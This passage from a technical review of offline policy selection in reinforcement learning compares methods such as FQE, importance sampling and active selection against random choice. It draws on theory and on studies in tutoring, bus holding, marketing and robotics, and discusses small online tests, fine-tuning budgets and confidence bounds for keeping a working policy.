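To check completeness, a deployer would need the exact expected targets for every function in the class, and these depend on the unknown transition probabilities. To check whether a candidate value function is close to optimal, they would need the optimal values, or at least a log that covers an optimal policy. Liu and colleagues accept that deployers often cannot verify this condition, and regard evaluation methods such as FQE as more robust for that reason.

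The newer tournament methods also depend on conditions. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that pairwise Bellman validation does nearly as well as the best candidate estimate, but the unweighted version needs a condition on how the environment's transitions interact with the logged data. The importance-weighted version avoids this condition, but its weights exist only where the logged data overlap with the candidate's behavior, and they have to be estimated.

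### What the bounds imply about beating a random choice

The lower bound concerns the hardest environment of a given size. In the chain, a single wrong action loses the whole return. Many real tasks allow recovery from mistakes, and many different sequences of actions earn similar returns. In the simulated sepsis problem, which has eight actions, FQE reached a rank correlation of 0.89 with 10,000 episodes. The worst-case figure for eight actions is 410,000 episodes, even when each episode has only five steps.

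A method can also beat random selection without being sound. For example, a method choosing among the ten policies worth 0.1 to 1.0 might find the best one 90% of the time and otherwise pick at random. It is not sound for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, because it returns the best policy only 91% of the time. But its picks are worth 0.955 on average, compared with 0.55 for a random pick.

Random selection is sound whenever the share of candidates more than ε below the best is at most δ. For example, if 96 of 100 policies are within ε of the best, a random pick is sound for δ = 0.05 even if the other four fail.

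The gain over random selection can also increase gradually as the log grows, long before selection becomes reliable. Suppose the last state of the 20-step chain always gives a reward of 1 or always gives a reward of 0, and the alternative is a fixed reward of 0.5. One logged visit to the last state is enough to choose correctly. With about a million episodes from a uniformly random behavior policy, the log has a 63% chance of containing such a visit. A method that picks at random when there is no visit achieves 63% of the maximum possible gain, but it still makes the wrong choice 18% of the time.

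Theory shows that no selection method can beat a random choice in every environment. Suppose two environments produce the same logs, but candidate A is worth 1 and B is worth 0 in the first, and the values are reversed in the second. A method that picks A with probability 0.7 beats a random pick by 0.2 in the first environment and falls short by 0.2 in the second. Any method that beats chance in one environment falls short by the same amount in the other. To choose well, a deployer in this position needs knowledge from outside the logs, for example that actions missing from them usually do harm. This result doesn't establish whether a given method will do better or worse than chance on a particular task, such as Walker2d.

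The closest result to a guarantee against chance comes from Doroudi and colleagues. They call a selection method fair if it picks the best policy at least as often as any other. With two candidates, this is the same as scoring at least the mean-policy score. If returns cannot be negative, importance sampling is fair for two policies when the number of episodes satisfies

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 2}{2}\left(\frac{w_1G_1+w_2G_2}{|V_1-V_2|}\right)^2$$

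where w is the largest possible importance weight for each policy, G its largest possible return and V its true value. Let the behavior policy choose between two actions at random, the candidates be deterministic, returns be at most 1, and the true values differ by 0.1. The sufficient number of episodes is about 550 for one step, 142,000 for five steps and 145 million for ten.

These numbers may be far higher than necessary, but importance sampling sometimes does need a huge log. Doroudi and colleagues describe a 50-step task with two actions in which only one sequence of actions earns the full reward. A candidate that always follows this sequence is better than a random behavior policy, but importance sampling needs more than 10¹⁴ episodes to rank it above that policy at least half the time.

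A deployer who knows the behavior policy can calculate the weights in this condition, but not the difference between the true values. Doroudi and colleagues therefore also give a procedure that doesn't need this difference. It picks a policy only when the two estimates differ by more than a margin. The margin grows with the largest weights, so the procedure would rarely pick a policy when episodes are long.

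With more than two candidates, a fair method can do worse than chance. Suppose a method picks the best of the ten policies 40% of the time and each of the two worst 30% of the time. This method is fair, but its average score is 0.49, below the random baseline of 0.55. No published theorem appears to bound the regret of offline selection relative to the mean-policy score when there are more than two candidates.

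## Deploying with field data, small online tests or no test at all

Deployers can't check most of the conditions behind the theorems, so results from similar applications matter. Recent studies have tried offline selection in teaching, transport and marketing. Many of the results are encouraging, but the studies often use a simulator to measure the true outcomes, and most of their main comparisons are not with a random pick.

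### Tutoring and sepsis treatment

The most direct evidence from real people comes from a college probability course. *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,288 students who used an intelligent tutoring system, a program that adapts course material to the student, over six semesters. The team used records from the first five semesters to choose among policies it had already trained, then assigned the chosen policies to students in the sixth and observed the true outcomes.

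The method chooses a policy for each new student using only what the system knows at the start. It groups past students by their starting characteristics, adds synthetic episodes to the small groups, and estimates how much each policy would improve on the behavior policy in each group. A new student gets the policy with the highest estimate for their group. For a group of n students with logged returns G and importance weights ρ, the estimated improvement is

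$$\hat D=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\rho_iG_i-G_i\big)$$

The estimate's variance is at most the square of the largest possible return times (1/ESS − 1/n), where n is the number of episodes. ESS is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted episodes that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. One group had only 45 students. If uneven weights reduced its effective sample size to 5, the standard deviation of the estimate could be as high as 42% of the largest possible return.

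Gao and colleagues report that learning outcomes improved by 208% over selection rules written by instructors, and by 136% over policies chosen by existing offline selection methods. These percentages don't show the absolute gain, since a rise from 0.05 to 0.154 is also 208%. They also combine the benefits of better estimates and of giving different students different policies. Neither comparison is with a random choice among the trained policies. The study's other application, sepsis treatment, used simulated patients.

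*HOPE* (Gao, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2023), an earlier method from an overlapping team, handles rewards that arrive only at the end, such as a final test score. It trains a model to divide the final reward among the individual steps, averages the model's rewards over similar students at steps where the choice of action matters most, and then applies weighted importance sampling. Gao and colleagues tested it on sepsis treatment and in a tutoring experiment with real students, and report that it predicted policies' returns better than existing estimators. This is evidence that HOPE evaluates policies accurately, but it doesn't show how much better HOPE's top-ranked policy was than a random pick.

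The same paper mentions earlier tutoring research that selected policies by expected cumulative reward, an older estimate that is not guaranteed to approach the true value as data accumulate. With real students, the selected policies were no more effective than random ones. "Random" here probably means policies that made random teaching decisions, not policies picked at random from a trained set.

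### Holding buses to keep them apart

Buses on a busy route tend to bunch together, because a late bus finds more passengers waiting and falls further behind. Operators can prevent this by briefly holding the following bus at a stop. Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, trained holding policies from logs in which no bus had been held. They treated an unusually slow trip between two stops as if the bus had been held, since a slow trip and a hold both make the bus arrive late at the next stop.

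The team then ranked policies trained under different settings. Each policy's score was the average value predicted at the end of training by its critic, the value function learned alongside it. The rank correlation between these scores and actual returns was 0.67. Both the training data and the returns came from a simulator fitted to GPS records of a 43-stop route in Chengdu, China, so no real bus followed these policies.

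The policies formed two clear groups, and the critic's values separated them. One group had failed to learn anything useful, and the other had mostly learned to hold buses well. With the best policy, the time between buses had a standard deviation of 96 seconds and the average hold was 28 seconds. The five policies with the highest critic values had standard deviations of 98 to 125 seconds and average holds of 15 to 44 seconds. Four of these five kept buses more evenly spaced than a policy trained online in the simulator, for the same holding time.

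Critic values had done poorly on the sepsis and humanoid tasks. Shen and colleagues suggest that their critics underestimated returns because the log mostly covered low-reward situations. Their critics therefore avoided the overestimates that make bad policies look good elsewhere. The paper gives no average return for the candidates, so the size of the gain over a random pick is unknown. The two groups suggest that much of the gain came from avoiding failed policies.

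### One-step decisions checked against randomized trials

Many businesses make a single decision about each customer, such as whether to send a retention offer. In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) tested rules that score everyone and treat the share with the highest scores. Three of the five datasets came from randomized trials with real outcomes, which give only a noisy estimate of each rule's true value. The other two had simulated outcomes, so the true values were known. Li made the logs by keeping trial records with probabilities that imitate a targeted campaign.

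The table shows how often two estimators picked the best candidate. One is the direct method, which predicts each person's outcome with and without treatment. The other is ordinary importance sampling.

| Candidates | Log | Direct method | Importance sampling | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Separate for each candidate | 0.656 | 0.573 | 0.33 |
| 3 | Shared, resembling one candidate | 0.679 | 0.573 | 0.33 |
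| 3 | Shared, unrelated to the candidates | 0.661 | 0.605 | 0.33 |
| 7 | Separate for each candidate | 0.358 | 0.313 | about 0.15 |
| 7 | Shared, resembling one candidate | 0.344 | 0.324 | about 0.15 |
| 7 | Shared, unrelated to the candidates | 0.338 | 0.322 | about 0.15 |

Both methods found the best candidate about twice as often as chance. The three-candidate test was fairly easy because one candidate scored people at random. If that candidate was never the best, a method that only ruled it out and guessed between the other two would be right half the time. The seven-candidate test was harder, and both methods missed the best candidate about two times in three.

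Finding the best candidate more often does not guarantee a higher average value. With seven candidates, importance sampling found the best one less often than the direct method but had slightly lower regret. It also chose the candidate that was easiest to evaluate up to 2.8 times as often as that candidate was really the best. This kind of error can make selection worse than chance, although here importance sampling still found the best candidate more often than a random choice would.

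Li's results also depended on knowing how likely the company had been to treat each person. When these probabilities were estimated from the log, the share of test settings in which importance sampling was off by more than 10% rose from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%. Doubly robust estimates hardly changed, so a company that has not recorded its past treatment probabilities has good reason to prefer doubly robust estimates.

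### Why one step is easier than many

With one decision per person, the importance weight is a single ratio instead of a product over many steps. Li kept every treatment probability at 0.02 or higher, so no weight could exceed 50.

If an ordinary A/B test treats half of 10,000 customers at random, any fixed rule agrees with about 5,000 of the logged decisions, and the analyst can average those customers' outcomes. But in the earlier example with 20 decisions per episode, a log of 10,000 episodes would usually contain none that match the policy on every decision.

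One-step decisions also avoid the repeated regressions of FQE. The analyst fits a model directly to observed outcomes, so errors can't pass from one round of targets to the next. It is still hard to tell when such a model is good enough. In Li's tests, the model's prediction error on held-out people identified inaccurate policy estimates no better than chance.

Personalization can also create large differences between policies. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (Alves, Laurentino and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated test in which treatment raised the response rate from 10% to 80% in one group, lowered it from 80% to 10% in another, and made no difference in a third. If the groups are equally large, treating everyone and treating no one both give a 47% response rate, while the best personalized rule gives 70%. Doubly robust estimates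 from 3,000 records clearly ranked personalized policies above fixed ones. Several personalized policies did about equally well, so choosing among them mattered much less.

### What a few random tests add

A deployer who can test some candidate policies online depends less on the offline estimates. In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov used the *NeoRL* results for Hopper to calculate Expected Online Performance, which is the expected return of the best policy among a given number chosen at random and tested online.

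| Algorithm | Policies trained | One tested | Four tested | Eight tested | All tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 3 | 1,794 | – | – | 2,179 |
| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| PLAS | 15 | 1,475 | 2,096 | 2,316 | 2,507 |
| BCQ | 12 | 1,325 | 1,826 | 1,986 | 2,062 |
| CRR | 12 | 1,013 | 1,545 | 1,636 | 1,668 |
| BREMEN | 12 | 883 | 1,439 | 1,691 | 1,795 |
| MOPO | 30 | 11 | 30 | 46 | 78 |

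CQL is the clear winner in the last column, which is what most papers would report. But behavior cloning is slightly ahead when a single policy is picked at random and deployed. Its best policy also scores higher (2,179) than the expected best of four CQL policies (2,161).

The first few tests help most. For CQL, going from one test to four adds 388 to the expected return, while going from eight to all 30 adds 441. These figures assume that a test reveals a policy's true value. In practice, a deployer may see only a few episodes of each policy and pick one that did well by chance.

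### Active offline policy selection

Offline estimates can help decide which policies to test. Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Active Offline Policy Selection*, start with an FQE estimate for every candidate, run one episode at a time, and use each result to decide which policy to run next. Their method assumes that policies taking similar actions earn similar returns, so testing one policy is also informative about similar ones.

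It represents these beliefs by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each policy's value an expected level, an uncertainty, and a correlation with every other policy's value. For candidates i and j, the covariance before any data is

$$K(\pi_i,\pi_j)=\sigma_k^2\,e^{-d(\pi_i,\pi_j)/\ell}$$

where d is the average distance between their actions in a sample of logged states, σ_k² is the variance of the policies' values, and ℓ controls how quickly the correlation falls with distance. Policies with identical actions have a correlation of 1.

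The model treats the offline estimate v̂_k as one more noisy measurement of policy k, alongside the returns r from its N_k test episodes. It combines them according to their precision:

$$y_k=\frac{\hat v_k/\sigma_v^2+\sum_{i=1}^{N_k} r_k^i/\sigma_r^2}{1/\sigma_v^2+N_k/\sigma_r^2}$$

If the offline estimate's error has a standard deviation of σ_v = 0.2 and a single episode's return has a standard deviation of σ_r = 0.4, the estimate counts as much as four episodes.

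Suppose policies A and B both have an FQE estimate of 0.6. The model's prior gives each policy's value a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two values. The two estimates raise both expected values to 0.56. Four test episodes of A then return only 0.3 on average. This lowers the expected value of A to 0.49 and, because the values are correlated, that of B to 0.52, although nobody has run B.

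To choose the next policy to run, the method adds a multiple of the uncertainty to each policy's expected value and picks the one with the highest total. Adding two standard deviations gives 0.70 for A and 0.76 for B, so B runs next. When the budget is used up, the method recommends the policy with the highest expected value.

Konyushkova and colleagues tested this on nine simulated control tasks with 50 candidates each, and on four robot manipulation tasks and three Atari games with 200 candidates each. They compared it with picking the candidate with the highest FQE estimate, and with uniform trials, which divide the test episodes evenly among the candidates without using the offline estimates. Within the budgets they tried, uniform trials did worse than FQE alone, because single episodes were noisier than the FQE estimates. The active method soon did better than both. On the manipulation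 tasks, it more than halved FQE's regret in under 100 episodes.

Increasing the number of candidates from 25 to 200 hardly changed the active method's performance but made uniform trials much worse. The additional policies were about as varied as the original ones, so testing a few still provided information about most of them. Modelling the similarity between policies improved the results in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

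The team also measured true outcomes on a real robot that stacks objects. Each experiment used 20 of 36 trained policies, and each evaluation was five stacking attempts with different sets of objects. FQE already ranked these policies very well, but the active method had lower regret after fewer than 200 evaluations. The researchers then used the model to choose five of 69 snapshots of the best policy. On the robot, all five did better than the existing version, by 1.6% to 5.0%. The team did not test five random snapshots for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from the model.

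Starting with poor estimates can be worse than starting with none. With importance sampling or DICE estimates and 50 test episodes, the active method improved on the estimates, but ignoring them could have worked better. The model treats estimation errors as equally large for all candidates, but FQE's errors on trained policies often vary in size. The method therefore tests a greatly overestimated policy early. The test should reveal the mistake, but only by running a bad policy. Konyushkova and colleagues assume that safety controls on the hardware would stop a dangerous policy.

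### Splitting a budget between testing and fine-tuning

A deployer can also use online episodes to keep training a policy. Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets*, divide the budget between testing and this further training, called fine-tuning:

1. Rank the candidates by their offline estimates, but give every candidate the behavior policy's value as its starting score.
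2. Fine-tune the first candidate on 10,000 environment steps and test it on another 10,000.
3. Fit a forecasting model to its scores so far, simulate how they might develop, and take an optimistic forecast, the 95th percentile.
4. Continue with the candidate that has the highest forecast, using the offline ranking to break ties among untested ones.
5. When the budget runs out, keep the version with the highest test score.

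The tests used 16 datasets for four simulated robots, with 16 candidates for each dataset. A score of 100 matches the best policy that fine-tuning any one candidate with the whole budget would produce.

| Approach | 160,000 steps | 320,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Highest offline estimate, no test | 31.0 | 29.4 |
| Highest offline estimate, then fine-tuning | 36.7 | 55.0 |
| Test all candidates equally, no fine-tuning | 78.5 | 75.1 |
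| Best candidate without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 75.3 |
| Combined method | 85.0 | 82.6 |

The smaller budget gave each of the 16 candidates 10,000 test steps, which is at least ten episodes. This was enough to find a policy nearly as good as the best, while the policy with the highest offline estimate scored 48 points lower. The paper doesn't report the candidates' mean score, so it doesn't show whether the offline choice beat a random one.

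Fine-tuning the policy chosen offline could raise or lower its score. On Hopper data from random actions, the score rose from 0.6 to 57.6. On one Walker2d dataset, it fell from 22.7 to 6.1, although another candidate scored 100 without fine-tuning. The combined method can switch to another candidate in such cases, but with 160,000 steps it has only eight rounds and can try at most half the candidates. Running the method from a random order would show how much the offline ranking contributes.

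The follow-up study, *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026), does include a random pick. Its method uses no offline estimates, because their accuracy can be limited. Instead, it forecasts each candidate's progress by fitting a straight line through the candidate's most recent scores. It then divides each forecast's shortfall from the best score so far by the forecast's uncertainty, and picks the candidate with the smallest result. If the best score is 60, a forecast of 55 with an uncertainty of 2 gives 2.5, while a forecast of 40 with an uncertainty of 10 gives 2, so the second candidate gets the next round.

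They tested it on nine environments, with 16 candidates for each dataset and a budget of a million steps. The average scores, on a similar scale, were:

| Approach | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random candidate, no fine-tuning | 16.3 |
| Best candidate, no fine-tuning | 28.6 |
| Random candidate, fine-tuned with the whole budget | 64.3 |
| All candidates, fine-tuned equally | 63.1 |
| Active selection and fine-tuning | 82.3 |

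Picking the best policy without fine-tuning would have gained only 12 points over a random pick, while fine-tuning a random pick gained 48. Active selection during fine-tuning added another 18. Its advantage was smaller on some tasks, such as Swimmer and Ant, where candidates often showed no progress for a long time and the method could use up its budget searching for one that improved.

In the earlier study, the best candidates were already good without fine-tuning. The studies used different tasks, datasets and budgets, so the reason for the difference isn't clear. A million steps is about a thousand full-length robot episodes, far more than a hospital could run with an untested treatment policy.

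### Keeping the working policy

Without any online test, a deployer can keep the working policy unless there is strong evidence that a candidate is better. One way is to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value and switch only if the bound is higher than the working policy's value:

$$\hat v(\pi)-z\cdot\text{SE}\;>\;J(\pi_{\text{working}})$$

SE is the standard error of the estimate, and z sets the level of confidence. Suppose the working policy gets a 50% response rate and a candidate has an estimated rate of 55%, based on 500 matching customers in an A/B test. The standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so the one-sided 95% bound is 51.3% and the candidate passes. But if it was the best of 50 candidates, its estimate may be high by luck, and the bound must account for that. A standard correction raises z from 1.64 to 3.09 and lowers the bound to 48.1%, so the company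 should keep its working policy. With 2,500 matching customers, the corrected bound would be 51.9% and the candidate would pass.

The best evidence for selecting by such bounds comes from one-step decisions. In the logarithmic smoothing experiments, the tightest bound never selected a policy worse than the behavior policy. For longer sequences, the *NeoRL* results show how much falling back on the working policy can help. On the medium-quality Walker2d data with 999 episodes, the working policy returned 2,547 and the best CQL policy 2,977. If the candidates ranged from about 0 to 2,977, a random pick would average about 1,390 and FQE's pick about 18. Keeping the working policy would have been far better than either, though it would have missed a possible gain of 430.

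A bound is useful only if it accounts for the errors that occur. Li's nominal 95% intervals for the direct method contained the true value only 89% of the time. When the policy had learned from the same people used to evaluate it, the estimates were also too high, by 6.9% of the policy's value on one dataset and 23.6% on another. Fitting only the outcome model on separate data increased this bias. Learning the policy on one part of the data and evaluating it on another reduced the bias by 58% to 92% on eight datasets with known true values. For long sequences, an FQE bound based on random variation alone would miss the systematic errors caused by actions absent from the log.

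### Choosing without estimates

A deployer who has no good working policy can use an algorithm that does well on average across its settings. In the Hopper table, a uniform pick from all 114 policies would return about 1,050 on average, while a random behavior cloning policy would return 1,794, or 71% more. A deployer would not have these true returns, so the choice of algorithm must rely on results from similar tasks. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov also found behavior cloning competitive at small budgets on stock trading, energy storage and the industrial plant, which gives some support for preferring it on new tasks. *NeoRL*'s 52-task study also found it competitive when estimators selected the policies.

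A deployer could also remove candidates that clearly fail and choose among the rest. Leaving out the 30 MOPO policies would raise the average of a random pick on Hopper from about 1,050 to 1,420. The deployer would have to recognize them without running them, and the bus study shows that a critic's values can sometimes identify failed policies. But such screening may not be enough, as Liu and colleagues found on Atari after excluding impossibly high estimates.

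A deployer could also fix the algorithm and all its settings before training, and deploy whatever policy results. Some benchmark designers find good settings on related tasks and then use them on the target task, so they need no online tests on the target task. This works only if good settings carry over. The 16 candidates in the second study by Bozkurt and colleagues all used a standard library's default settings, or half the default batch size or learning rate. On three maze tasks, a candidate picked at random scored −13 on average, where a policy that acts at random scores 0. Even with the same settings, different seeds and starting positions could lead to very different policies.

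### The risk of a single draw

A random pick achieves the mean-policy score only on average. With ten candidates, it selects the worst one 10% of the time. Suppose one algorithm always produces a policy worth 0.5, while another produces a policy worth 0.7 eight times out of ten and a worthless one the other two times. The second has the higher mean, 0.56, so a company that trains a separate policy for each of a hundred sites might prefer it. A hospital deploying a single policy might prefer the first to avoid the risk of complete failure.

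For this reason, *Comparing Model-free and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the 2022 study of industrial control, reports the tenth percentile, which 90% of results exceed. In the example, the tenth percentile is 0.5 for the first algorithm and 0 for the second, so ranking by it reverses the order given by the means.

Online tests carry a similar risk. A deployer who tests five of ten candidates at random has a 50% chance of testing the worst one. Expected Online Performance measures only the best policy found, not any harm done by the others. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov therefore warn that it has limited use where a bad trial could be dangerous.
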